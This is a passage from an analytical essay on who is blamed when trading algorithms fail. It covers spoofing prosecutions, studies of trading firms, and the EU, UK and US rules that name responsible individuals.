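The evidence was stronger in the case against Michael Coscia, an American commodities trader. The appeals court's opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), describes two programs that Coscia commissioned from a designer named Jeremiah Park and used for about ten weeks in 2011.

To sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price, for example, Coscia's software placed a small sell order and then much larger buy orders at rising prices. The large orders made demand look strong, somebody bought the five contracts, and the software cancelled the large orders. It then did the reverse to buy the contracts back more cheaply. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

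Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as any part of one traded, or once the small order had gone through. About 36% of his small orders on the Chicago exchange traded, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. Investigators asked Coscia why the program withdrew large orders at risk of trading but not small ones, and he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him on every count. He was sentenced to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

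His best argument was that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so cancelling proves very little. The court answered that an honest trader places an order hoping it will trade and cancels if something changes, whereas a spoofer intends to cancel from the start.

That distinction is harder to draw for software than for a person, because a legitimate program's conditions for cancelling are also written in advance. For instance, a program might properly withdraw an order when prices move, to avoid trading at an outdated price. Coscia's rules were recognizable as improper because they left his large orders almost no chance of trading. Park's testimony about the instructions then connected those rules to what Coscia wanted. Law360 (2017) reported that Judge Ripple had pointed to this testimony during the appeal as critical to proving intent.

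### Why the law looks for the person who chose

The American spoofing law requires "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Software only follows its rules, so a court looks for that intent in a person who wanted those rules and knew what they would do. In Coscia's case, that person was Coscia himself, who had ordered the program. Park, who wrote it, was a witness and not a defendant. Thakkar had also written software for someone else, but prosecutors could not show that he shared his customer's purpose.

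An intent requirement therefore works against the moral crumple zone by shifting attention from whoever is nearest when a program misbehaves to whoever decided how it should behave. A supervising trader who unknowingly ran a colleague's spoofing program would have a good defence, no matter how many of its orders appeared on the trader's screen.

Because spoofing requires intent, carelessness falls under other laws. Waddell wanted its orders to trade, so it was not spoofing, even though its algorithm probably did far more damage than Sarao's. If a program learned through trial and error to place deceptive orders that nobody had asked for, intent would also be difficult to prove, and there might be a responsibility gap.

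Once prosecutors have found someone with bad intentions, there is also a risk that he will be blamed for harm he did not intend. Sarao meant to make money by placing orders he planned to cancel, and no evidence suggests that he wanted or expected the market to collapse. But his cheating was deliberate and lasted five years, which made it easy to believe that he was to blame for the crash as well.

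Coscia's conviction and Sarao's guilty plea matched blame to control, because each man chose to deceive and could have stopped on any trading day. The public story that Sarao caused the Flash Crash blamed him for more than he controlled. He controlled his own program but not Waddell's order, the high-frequency firms or the buyers who withdrew. If the automated system that failed was the market as a whole, he was a moral crumple zone for public blame, though an unusual one, since he was guilty of something else. The prosecution of Thakkar also went beyond what the government could prove he knew. Whoever at Waddell chose an algorithm with no price limit had more influence over the crash than Sarao or Thakkar, but has not been publicly named.

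## How trading firms and exchanges assign responsibility

A regulator's order describes a failure as an investigator saw it months or years later. It rarely shows how a trading firm divides knowledge and authority on an ordinary day, or how it treats staff after an error too small to reach the news. A few researchers have interviewed people in the industry about their work, and some have watched them do it. Their studies are good evidence about who understands an algorithm and who can stop it, but much weaker evidence about blame, because neither of the two most detailed studies describes a firm punishing anyone for a software failure.

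### Accidents without a culprit

The larger of these is *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, by the sociologists Min and Borch (2022). It draws on 189 interviews that they and their colleagues conducted at 141 institutions between September 2017 and December 2020. Most of the interviews were at firms that specialize in algorithmic trading, and the rest were with brokers, exchange officials, regulators, technology suppliers and large investors.

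Min and Borch start from normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow developed from the accident at Three Mile Island, also Elish's first example. Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever the people running them do, often without any human error. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand, which he called complex interactions. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that the output of one part feeds straight into the next and leaves people little time or opportunity to step in.

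Automated markets have both features. Trading algorithms at competing firms monitor the same lists of waiting orders, and the fastest can respond within millionths of a second. The same share may trade on several exchanges, so a price change on one quickly spreads to the others. In terms of the control test, complex interactions deprive a supervising trader of information, and tight coupling deprives them of time. If Perrow is right, it will usually be unfair to blame a trader for a market-wide accident, but there may be nobody else it would be fair to blame.

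On the afternoon of the 2010 Flash Crash, for example, the New York Stock Exchange's public price reports for several stocks ran more than 20 seconds late on average, while the faster data it sold directly to trading firms was about 0.008 seconds late. Many firms compare the two sources to check that their algorithms are not acting on bad data, and their systems automatically stopped trading when the sources disagreed. Each firm's pause was sensible, but together the pauses removed buyers from a market that was already short of them. The CFTC and SEC concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role. Later work by Aldrich and colleagues, which Min and Borch cite, gave the data delays more weight.

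A manager who had insisted on that safety check would have helped cause the crash by being careful. The theory's best contribution to the subject is to show that disciplining the manager for this would be absurd.

Normal accident theory gives firms a convenient excuse. Perrow seems to have seen this danger, since he refused to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident and blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers. Min and Borch count collapses like Knight Capital's among the accidents the theory predicts, which seems to understate Knight's responsibility. Tight coupling explains why a single missed server cost so much so quickly, but not why Knight left the old code in place for nine years.

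### A severed cable at Tyler Capital

High-reliability theory is more optimistic. It grew out of research on organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Researchers attribute this record to habits that a firm could copy. Staff look for and report small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely and prepare to recover from surprises. When something goes wrong, the person with the most relevant expertise takes charge, whatever their rank.

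Min and Borch looked for these habits at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that trades with its own money, mainly in futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Since 2014, its software has devised its own strategies from data, so no trader writes the rule behind a particular trade. The researchers interviewed 18 of the staff, some more than once, visited three times over a year and a half, and read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports.

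In one of the incidents, in February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables connecting Tyler's office to its system in America. The firm's network supplier had laid the cables far apart so that a single accident would not sever both. Tyler's software ran on a computer beside the exchange and could keep trading, but staff in London could no longer monitor its orders at full speed.

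When an automatic alert showed that Tyler had lost the connection, the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had written in advance. He consulted Tyler's engineers, the network supplier and the exchange, and switched to a manual monitoring tool from the exchange. The tool was slightly slower than the lost connection. He decided it was not good enough and used the kill switch, although the software had done nothing wrong. According to Min and Borch, firms routinely use the kill switch when they face excessive losses, but Tyler used it only because the firm could not monitor its trading closely enough.

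All this took almost 30 minutes, about twice as long as the Citigroup algorithm ran. Min and Borch admit this is slow for a market that moves in microseconds, though they expect most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. They conclude that firms need automatic safeguards as well as good habits.

The head of trading easily passes the control test. He knew what he could and could not see, he had time because the software was behaving normally, and the procedure gave him the authority to act. Knight's technology team had no such procedure. Tyler also had an easier decision because it traded only for itself. It lost some of its own business by disconnecting, whereas Knight would have interrupted its customers' trading.

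The connection came back about twelve hours later, and staff checked the system and reconciled every order. They also held a post-mortem to find the root cause and assess their own response. Min and Borch do not report that anyone received praise or blame. But a ship's anchor had caused the outage, so nobody at Tyler had to admit to a mistake. An expensive error by one of the firm's own programmers would be a much better test of whether people there can report failures safely.

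In the autumn of 2018, Tyler paid an American law firm to simulate a disaster in which several faults combined to make the software build up huge positions and set off a market panic while the firm's usual monitoring was not working. Staff had to relax some of the real controls to make this scenario possible. The lawyers then held a mock litigation and asked the questions a regulator would be likely to ask. They judged the protections around the software "extremely strong", but Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards. This was a rare test of whether a firm could account for what its software did, although the lawyers were working for the firm they judged.

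Tyler is an unusual firm. Min and Borch think it has probably gone further than most of its competitors, and it agreed to let them use its name, possibly because it hoped to set a standard for the industry. They checked what staff told them against documents and other interviews, and came to believe that the firm was sincere.

### Traders who see only part of the system

Other firms deliberately keep their traders from knowing how the whole system works. Lange (2016), in *Organizational Ignorance*, observed five high-frequency trading firms for between a few hours and six weeks each. She also drew on 82 interviews with traders, lawyers, compliance officers, technology suppliers and others in the industry. She combined material from several firms into one account to protect her sources.

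When Lange sat with traders and asked about their work, they often replied, "That I don't know." At first she suspected they were keeping secrets. A lawyer who worked for trading firms told her they might really not know, and one trader later said he knew "in theory" what the software should contain but could not have coded it himself.

Very fast trading strategies tend to be short and simple, so an employee who knew one completely could take it to a rival. To prevent this, many firms divide the work using what Lange calls the vertical model. A trader works out a strategy, and developers turn pieces of it into code. Each developer may serve several traders but sees only fragments of any strategy. A separate team sets price limits, guards against typing errors and defines the loss at which the system should stop. Some firms instead let a whole team see the entire strategy, but they consider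 this riskier because more people could leave with it.

One trader compared working under the vertical model to doing a jigsaw with no picture. Managers may also lack an overall view. A partner at a company that ran technology for trading firms told Lange that in some cases "the head of trading doesn't know what that algo is doing".

Under the control test, a trader at such a firm could not be expected to prevent a defect in code they are not allowed to read. They might be able to stop the algorithm if it behaved strangely, but they would find it harder to spot strange behaviour without knowing what normal behaviour looks like. An employer that withholds this knowledge to protect its secrets has a poor case for blaming the trader later. Devitt's view that ignorance does not excuse people who kept themselves uninformed counts against the managers who designed the arrangement, not the traders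 who worked under it.

In a footnote, Lange comes close to describing how a moral crumple zone might form. She mentions the suspicion that ignorance is useful because nobody can be held accountable for what they do not know. One of her informants gave a more practical explanation, saying that the vertical model makes it easier to comply with regulations. Managers may not understand the code, but they know who worked on which part and when, so they can "assign responsibility to single individuals if something goes wrong".

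This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a firm's structure could determine in advance who will take the blame, but it is one informant's account of what managers could do. Lange did not observe a failure or see anyone blamed for one.

Such a record would also be a poor guide to fault. At Knight, anyone relying on it would probably have blamed the technician who missed a server, because that was the last step before the failure. But the fault lay in how several years of changes interacted, and under the vertical model it might be nobody's job to check that.

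The traders were also partly pretending not to know what their algorithms were doing. One trader let Lange watch him work but first turned off the screen that showed his code. He knew she could not read it, but he worried that his colleagues would see him showing it to her. Some time later, when everyone else had gone home, he explained in great detail how he had built the system. So a trader who says after a failure that they did not know what the algorithm was doing may be telling the truth or may be saying what the firm's traders are expected to say. A log of which files the trader had opened would be better evidence.

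### People who answer for code they did not write

Compliance officers, who make sure that a firm follows the rules, are often even further from the software. Lenglet (2011), in *Conflicting Codes and Codings*, treats a trading algorithm as subject to two kinds of code, the software itself and the rules about acceptable conduct that it has to satisfy. Lenglet observes that algorithms sometimes "mess up" or put traders in situations where they "cannot go backwards", so it matters that someone checks the software against the rules beforehand. But an officer who knows the rules well may be unable to read the program. Lawyers and technology suppliers also complained to Lange that high-frequency firms would not give them access to the whole company.

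Regulation can strengthen the compliance officer's position. A 2013 German law required firms to tag their algorithms so that regulators can tell which one made a trading decision. Min and Borch cite research that found the rule gave compliance officers more power and brought them closer to the firm's daily operations. The finding is tentative, and the regulators interviewed for the research may have viewed their own work too favorably. A tag identifies only the algorithm, so the firm still has to decide whether to hold the trader, the developer or the manager responsible for it.

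*The practical consequences of the transformation of the UK fixed income, currency, and commodity markets* (Culley, 2024) is a thesis on conduct risk, which is roughly the risk that a firm's behaviour will harm its customers or the market. In 2021 Culley interviewed 35 people, most of them based in Britain, who worked for investment firms, technology suppliers, consultancies and regulators. His biography in an earlier research review, *Conduct risks and their mitigation in algorithmic trading firms*, lists about 14 years in compliance and a senior post at a major investment firm. This experience probably helped him ask good questions, but it may also have made him more sympathetic to compliance officers than to the people they supervise. Interviewees may also have been careful about admitting a breach to someone in his profession.

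Culley found that employees' understanding of conduct risk closely matched the values their employers stated publicly. This is mildly reassuring, but people can repeat a company's values without knowing how to respond to 284 alerts on a screen.

Culley's findings on technical rules are more useful. Part of his thesis examines how British firms comply with the detailed European rules on algorithmic trading, including those on staffing, real-time monitoring and kill functions. Interviewees understood some of the technical requirements well, but Culley also reports signs of fatigue and complacency, pressure to cut costs, and worries about whether firms could control the algorithms their clients used.

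Several of these problems appeared at Citigroup, whose monitoring team was short of staff. A supervisor may have authority and a kill function and still fail to use them because the team is too small or because an important alert looks like the many before it. Such a failure results mainly from a decision about the budget, even if the person at the screen seems careless.

A broker may let a client's algorithm trade through the broker's own connection to the exchange. The broker can set limits and cut the client off, but it did not write the algorithm and may know too little about its intended behavior to foresee a failure. It is therefore fairer to blame the broker for failing to set limits than for the client's bad code.

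Culley describes senior managers as usually working several layers above the people who deal with the market and struggling to set a tone that reaches those people. Senior managers can decide how many people watch the algorithms and which controls are mandatory, but they learn what a running algorithm is doing only if someone below them reports it. A rule that makes them personally answerable is therefore easier to defend when it covers staffing and controls than when it covers what the software did in a particular minute.

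Culley proposes compulsory qualifications for key staff in algorithmic trading. Training would help with the information part of the control test, because supervisors would better understand what they see on screen, but it wouldn't give them more time or authority. It could also make a supervisor easier to blame, because the firm could cite the qualification as proof that the person should have known better. He also proposes a regime for recognized software vendors, which could make the companies that write the programs share responsibility. Without such a regime, Everbright's supplier could rely on the terms of its contract.

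### Notices from four exchanges

Exchanges can discipline people who trade on them. Culley analysed 799 enforcement notices from the American metals exchange COMEX, the London Metal Exchange, and ICE's European and American futures exchanges. Exchanges once mostly had to police traders on their own trading floors, but now they have to detect and deter misconduct by people all over the world, including many who are not members of the exchange.

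Culley was more interested in whether the notices would change anyone's behaviour than in the legal merits of these cases. He asked, for example, whether readers could understand them and would find the message acceptable and relevant. He also measured the difficulty of the English in the notices announcing the heaviest trading penalties since 2007, a useful check if many of the intended readers work in another language. He concluded that the exchanges' record in reducing conduct risk was a "mixed picture".

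That conclusion is about deterrence, and a penalty can deter people even if it falls on the wrong person. A firm that has seen an exchange fine a junior trader may well improve its controls, even if the trader had little influence over them. Judging whether exchanges blame people fairly requires comparing each penalty with what the person knew and could have done. Counting notices is not enough. Exchanges issue a notice only when they decide to act, so the notices leave out failures that ended with a private warning or no action.

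The types of misconduct that Culley illustrates include "failure to supervise or train." This charge can correct an unfair distribution of blame, because it faults whoever should have prepared the trader or provided better oversight. But it could also make the distribution less fair. If a firm assigns a junior employee to watch an algorithm they do not understand, that employee is the supervisor, at least on paper. The charge is fair only if it is brought against the person who decided on training and staffing levels.

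### Does fear of blame keep people quiet?

A common argument against punishing individuals for errors is that staff who expect punishment will hide small mistakes and near misses, which are the firm's best warnings of a large failure. High-reliability theory partly depends on this argument, since in that theory people must report problems early and the organization must give them reasons to do so. The counterargument is that supervisors have more reason to check limits, read alerts and ask awkward questions when they risk a personal penalty than when they know the firm will pay the fine. Governments relied on similar reasoning when they introduced personal accountability rules after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

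This research gives little support to either side. A proper test would compare error reports at firms that punish mistakes with those at similar firms that do not, and none of these studies does so. Tyler Capital had frequent checks and apparently frank discussions, but the cable incident gave nobody a reason to be afraid.

The market incidents offer a little evidence that people try to avoid blame. The best example is the reported tampering with Everbright's trading system after it failed. If the report is accurate, fear of blame led someone to damage evidence that others needed to understand the failure, which is worse than keeping quiet.

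Citigroup and Knight, by contrast, had plenty of warnings, but nobody acted on them. Nothing in the regulators' accounts suggests that anyone there kept quiet out of fear.

The case for personal penalties is stronger for managers than for technicians or traders. A manager who receives an audit report has time to read it and investigate further, and usually has the authority to order a repair, so the threat of a penalty could plausibly change what they do. The threat is much less likely to help someone who has only a few seconds to react or does not know the software is faulty. It would not cure alert fatigue, and could make it worse if nervous managers added more alerts to protect themselves.

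Other things besides penalties can make people careful. The owners of small trading firms often have their own money at stake, and Min and Borch think this gives them a reason to supervise closely. Tyler's mock litigation also led to better monitoring, although nobody faced a real charge. Large banks could copy the mock litigation but not the owners' incentive, because the people who run large banks mostly risk other people's money.

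During a failure, speed matters more than any later report. In Foresight's *Structured interviews of computer based traders*, a study for a British government project, senior people in computer-based trading stressed that informal communication was critical in dealing with outages. People call someone they know and ask what is happening. This works only if the person who answers is willing to admit that the problem may be on their side.

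Suppose that Knight's technician had realized at 9:31 that one server lacked the new code. Reporting this immediately could have prevented much of the loss, because the technology team would have known to deal with that server and leave the other seven alone. But a technician who expected to be fired for the omission would have had a reason to wait and hope the cause was something else. Knight could have removed that reason by promising beforehand to treat promptly reported errors more leniently than concealed ones. It could still have punished a manager who ignored the report.

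## Financial rules that name a responsible person

Financial rules limit trading firms' choice of who answers for an algorithm. European law makes firms put particular people in charge of approving and monitoring it. British law adds a senior manager whom regulators can fine personally, and American rules require a signature from the chief executive and an exam for the algorithm's designer. These rules differ in how much power they give the people they name. Someone who must answer for a system but cannot change or stop it risks becoming a moral crumple zone, but a rule that gives that person a kill function or a veto may protect them.

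### The trader in charge and the independent monitor

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which has applied since January 2018. Britain kept a version in its own law when it left the EU, so firms in London have much the same duties.

Most of the duties fall on the firm, but it can meet them only by assigning tasks to people. Senior management must designate someone to authorize each new algorithm and each substantial update. Someone must also review any material change to the live system before it is made. For every material change to the software, the firm must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

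At Knight Capital, a rule like this would have required the review that the firm lacked. It would also have given investigators the technician's name almost immediately. But the managers who left Power Peg in place would not have appeared in a log of changes, which lists only people who changed something.

The regulation is less specific about who can stop an algorithm. A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and it must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. No provision expressly gives the trader access, so a firm could hold a trader responsible for orders that only a colleague could cancel in an emergency.

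A firm can override a hard block imposed by its pre-trade controls only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function has to verify the order, and a designated individual has to authorize it. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds that traders should not override a hard block themselves, even with someone else's consent, before a thorough review of the limits behind it.

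The regulation also requires a system to switch itself off after repeating a strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. If Goldman Sachs had been required to designate someone, it would have been much easier to determine whether the employee who lifted its circuit breakers was authorized to lift them.

While an algorithm is running, both the trader in charge of it and either risk management or an independent control function must monitor it in real time. The second monitor must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of its traders, and it thinks an IT department lacks the powers to challenge a trader.

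Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, but fast alerts did not help Citigroup's cover team. The regulation also requires enough staff with the skills to follow up alerts, which is probably more important than faster alerts. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order details again. That might well have helped the Citigroup trader notice the wrong field.

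Under the control test, the regulation does most to strengthen the independent monitor's authority. It also improves the trader's information, because the firm must tell the trader in charge about any change to how its systems function. It can do little about the time available to respond. It requires staff who monitor trading to "respond to operational and regulatory issues in a timely manner", but nobody can respond in time to a fault that does its damage in two seconds, as Everbright's did.

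This is one of the few duties the regulation places directly on staff, but the regulation sets no penalty for a trader who is too slow. MiFID II lets national regulators penalize managers and other individuals for a firm's breach if national law makes them responsible for it, so whether a trader can be penalized depends partly on the country. An EU banking directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, requires banks to put each senior manager's duties in writing. This should make it easier to work out which manager to question.

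ESMA holds a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules, and expects the firm to be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Everbright's dispute with its supplier would not have been a defence under these rules, although the firm might still have had a contractual claim.

### Names and codes in transaction reports

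European and British firms also report their transactions to regulators, and two fields in each report identify the person or algorithm responsible for each decision. Field 57 is for the decision to buy or sell, according to the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. Field 59 is for decisions about how to carry out the trade, such as which exchange to use, according to the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*. Each algorithm has its own code, which the firm must use consistently and never assign to another algorithm.

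These fields are meant to help catch market abuse. *RTS 22* (2016), the EU text that sets them out, says that "persons or computer algorithms" that make investment decisions may be responsible for such abuse. Like the tags that German law requires, the code that identifies an algorithm helps only if the firm can connect it to a person.

Often a person and an algorithm both contribute, as when a trader picks an execution algorithm and the algorithm times the individual orders. The firm must decide which is "primarily responsible" for the execution, using criteria it set in advance.

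This lets the firm write criteria that almost always identify the trader, who did not choose the individual orders, or almost always identify the algorithm, which leaves no human name in the execution field. The entry does not determine who is legally to blame, but an investigator is likely to start with it.

Britain will soon collect fewer of these names. According to the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), new rules taking effect on 3 April 2028 will cut the number of fields in a report from 65 to 52. Exchanges and other trading venues file reports for members that are not subject to the reporting rules, many of them foreign. The FCA (2026) confirmed that venues will no longer have to identify a human decision-maker at these firms. They will instead enter the code NPEX, which means only that a person made the decision. If an algorithm made the decision, venues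 will still have to identify it.

The FCA gave two good reasons for this. Venues do not oversee the people concerned, so their data often contains errors, and having to provide personal details may discourage foreign firms from trading in Britain. The FCA plans to ask the trading firm, or a foreign authority, when it needs a name. That will work only if the firm kept good records. Under guidance in the new rules (FCA, 2026), a firm also counts as making an investment decision for a client when it supervises the person who made it. The firm therefore has the duty to report, whoever's name goes in the field.

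### Senior managers and reasonable steps

Britain's main rule on personal accountability in finance is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and has covered nearly all financial firms since December 2019. People in the most senior posts need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. In a 2018 statement, the Prudential Regulation Authority said it expects banks to make clear which senior manager is responsible for algorithmic trading.

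If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the senior manager in charge of that activity, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament had passed an earlier version that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but replaced it before it took effect.

What counts as reasonable depends on the manager's position. The FCA considers what the manager knew or should have known, how long they had been in the post, and whether they delegated to competent people and then checked on them. This is similar to the control test, but over months or years rather than minutes. A manager who took over a desk last week can hardly be held responsible for a gap that has existed since 2013, but that excuse becomes weaker with each new audit report.

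Firms must certify every year that certain employees below the senior managers are fit and proper. In algorithmic trading, these include people who approve the deployment of an algorithm or a material change to it, and people responsible for monitoring whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations. The regulator does not approve these employees in advance.

The FCA's basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence, apply to almost everyone at a financial firm. This includes traders and programmers, even though writing the code does not by itself require a certificate. To establish a breach, the FCA has to show that the person acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard, so an honest typing error or coding slip might not be enough.

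In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could replace them with something lighter. The proposal would keep the senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps. A lighter system would save firms a lot of paperwork, but the yearly certificate is one of the few things that make a firm list who approves its algorithms.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Most kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but some inventories did not list who was approved to operate each algorithm. Some firms also had not made clear who was responsible for the pre-trade controls or for important steps in deploying an algorithm. The FCA said that firms must clearly define which individuals manage their controls.

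Unclear ownership of pre-trade controls matters because these controls would have prevented several of the failures described earlier. When a limit has no owner, no one in particular is responsible for noticing that it is too loose, and after a failure the trader's name may be the only one on record.

The FCA's examples of good practice include firms that require a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small. This means the person with the most authority knows about every change, but a manager who approves dozens a week may end up clicking through them, as the Citigroup trader clicked through the alerts. Requiring the senior manager's approval only for material changes would probably lead to better decisions, as long as someone checks that staff are classifying changes correctly. Some firms in the review already check this.

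After the review, the FCA asked two firms for attestations to make sure that they made improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Attestations are formal confirmations that senior people normally sign.

### Guidance on algorithms that learn

Naming an approver works best when it is clear which version of the software that person approved. This is harder with an algorithm that learns from data, because many small adjustments may add up to a large change in its behaviour, so that it no longer matches what was approved. ESMA warns that this could happen without anyone testing the result. It advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

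ESMA's guidance on AI is addressed to firms and does not create a new responsible person. In Britain, the FCA's position is that a manager responsible for an activity is also responsible for any AI used in it, and there is no special senior manager for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of the year on what it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The request was sensible, because the "reasonable steps" standard is hard to apply to a system whose behaviour even its developers cannot fully predict. American regulators have also relied mostly on existing rules. In 2024 FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, reminded its members that those rules apply to AI as they do to other technology.

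### A chief executive's signature and a designer's exam

The American market access rule requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Those controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them.

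*Constructing Envelopes*, by Marti, Lawrence and Steele, gives some reason to think that a chief executive's certificate can be meaningful even if the executive cannot read the code. The researchers studied how regulators and others responded to high-frequency trading in the United States between 2009 and 2016. They describe the result as an "envelope", a boundary that restricts what algorithms can do without changing the algorithms themselves. They found that people with different kinds of expertise could build one even though nobody completely understood how the algorithms worked.

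If they are right, it is fair to hold a chief executive responsible for the limits around an algorithm, because someone can show a non-programmer that the system rejects an order for $5 billion. It would be much less fair to ask the same person to guarantee that the code contains no mistakes.

One weakness of the signature is that a yearly certificate may become a routine document that other people prepare. Knight's chief executive had signed one, and it did not prevent the failure.

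FINRA's rule applies to people much closer to the code. Since January 2017, anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares and similar securities has had to register as a securities trader and pass an exam. So has anyone responsible for supervising or directing that work day to day. FINRA wants each firm to have at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and its technical implementation and can judge whether the result complies with the rules.

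Requiring designers to register is a sensible response to the divided knowledge that Lange found at high-frequency firms. It ensures that they know the rules and makes it easier for FINRA to discipline someone who breaks them. But a junior programmer who codes pieces of someone else's design does not have to register, and registration doesn't give designers the power to delay a launch or switch anything off.

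### One faulty algorithm under each set of rules

Suppose a firm's head of electronic trading approves a new version of an execution algorithm. Because of a programmer's mistake, when only part of a small order trades, the algorithm counts the whole order as unfilled and sends it again. The tests did not include partly filled orders. The next morning a trader starts the algorithm to sell 200,000 shares for a client. An alert about unusual selling appears within five seconds, but the trader takes four minutes to work out what is happening and cancel. By then the algorithm has sold 300,000 shares.

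| Person | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Named in the firm's change records | Also needs a yearly certificate | Must register if supervising the design work day to day |
| Trader monitoring the algorithm | Has an explicit duty to monitor and respond | Same duty; conduct rules also apply | FINRA's trader registration and conduct rules normally apply |
| Programmer | Named in the firm's change records | Also subject to conduct rules | Must register if primarily responsible for the design or a significant change |
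| Senior manager or chief executive | Liability depends on national law | Senior manager must have taken reasonable steps | Chief executive certifies the broker's controls |

In all three places, the firm is the regulator's most likely target. It had no check that compared the total sold with the client's original order. ESMA expects firms to make this comparison because an execution algorithm might get stuck in a loop.

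Under the control test, most of the blame would fall on whoever should have supplied that check. The programmer could have prevented the error by being more careful, but every programmer makes mistakes, which is why firms test code. The approver had the authority to postpone the launch and could have asked whether the tests covered partly filled orders. The trader could not have prevented the fault. Four minutes is a reasonable time to take to understand a strange alert, although a trader who saw the total pass 200,000 should have cancelled at once.

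It is hard to tell from the table who should have supplied the missing check. It might be someone in risk management, the approver, or nobody in particular. The EU regulation requires a firm to have pre-trade controls and a named approver for each software change, but not a named owner for each control. In Britain, the senior manager would probably have to explain why the check was missing. In the United States, the same question would lead to the chief executive, who signed the certificate. The British and American rules are therefore better than the EU's at reaching people who don't appear in the software's records because they made no changes to it.

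### Few penalties for individuals

British and American rules let regulators pursue people well above the trader, but regulators have seldom done so over faulty trading software. There appears to be no published case in which a British regulator penalized a senior manager or certified employee for a malfunctioning trading algorithm. In the Citigroup case, regulators fined the firm.

The closest British case involved TSB, an ordinary bank. In 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier responsible for the move. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million. Abarca did not write the faulty software, but he had the authority, and months, to question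 whether the supplier was ready. He would pass the control test, at least for supervising the supplier.

American regulators have penalized individuals under the market access rule at least once. In 2014 the broker Wedbush Securities agreed to pay $2.44 million for letting its customers' traders, many of them anonymous and overseas, send orders to exchanges without adequate controls. Two officials in its market access business agreed to pay more than $85,000 combined. They had long been in a position to improve those controls, so this case too looks more like ordinary responsibility than a moral crumple zone. No chief executive appears to have been personally penalized over the certificate.

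Both cases involved managers who had time to act, rather than staff reacting to an emergency. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from two cases how regulators would treat a trader who responded slowly to an alert.

The shortage of cases may have several causes. Proving that a firm lacked a control is easier than proving that a particular manager acted unreasonably, especially when several managers held the post over the years. A firm can also settle quickly and pay from its own funds, whereas an individual with a career at stake has more reason to fight. Most managers may also have taken reasonable steps. But if regulators almost never test whether they did, the threat of a personal penalty may seem remote.

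### Should managers answer for what they cannot control?

Under the controllability principle in management accounting, firms should judge people only on what they can influence. A shop manager, for example, should answer for the shop's wage bill but not for a recession. Applied strictly to trading, the principle would clear senior managers and most traders of blame for a bug introduced by a programmer elsewhere in the firm, although the traders might still answer for how they responded to it.

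The controllability principle seems fair, and the control test relies on the same intuition. But accountants have raised good objections to the principle. In *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*, Antle and Demski (1988) showed that an outcome can be worth considering even if the manager does not fully control it, because it may reveal something about what the manager did.

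Suppose that half of all managers are careful, and that serious trading failures occur each year at 1% of desks with careful managers and 5% of desks with careless ones. Among 2,000 desks, there would be about 10 failures under careful managers and 50 under careless ones. A failure therefore raises the probability that the manager was careless from 50% to about 83%. This is good evidence and justifies an investigation, but a regulator that punished the manager after every failure would punish a careful one in about a sixth of cases.

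The "reasonable steps" standard deals with this problem by treating a failure as a reason to investigate and punishing managers only for their own conduct. In the same example, it would also give managers a slightly stronger incentive to be careful. Being careful would lower a manager's yearly risk of punishment from 5% to 1% if every failure brought a penalty, and from 5% to zero if only careless managers were punished. This assumes that investigators can tell careful managers from careless ones, and they will sometimes get it wrong.

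It also assumes that the penalty is large enough to matter. With a fine the size of Abarca's, a five-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth about £4,100 a year, which is not much to a senior banker. Damage to the banker's career is presumably a greater deterrent, but it too is weaker if regulators investigate only a small fraction of failures.

A different objection is that holding managers accountable for more than they directly control can be useful because it encourages them to gain more control. Robert Simons, a management scholar at Harvard, calls the difference between what people answer for and what they control the "entrepreneurial gap" and argues that companies may create it deliberately. People who need better results than their own resources allow have to persuade colleagues to help them.

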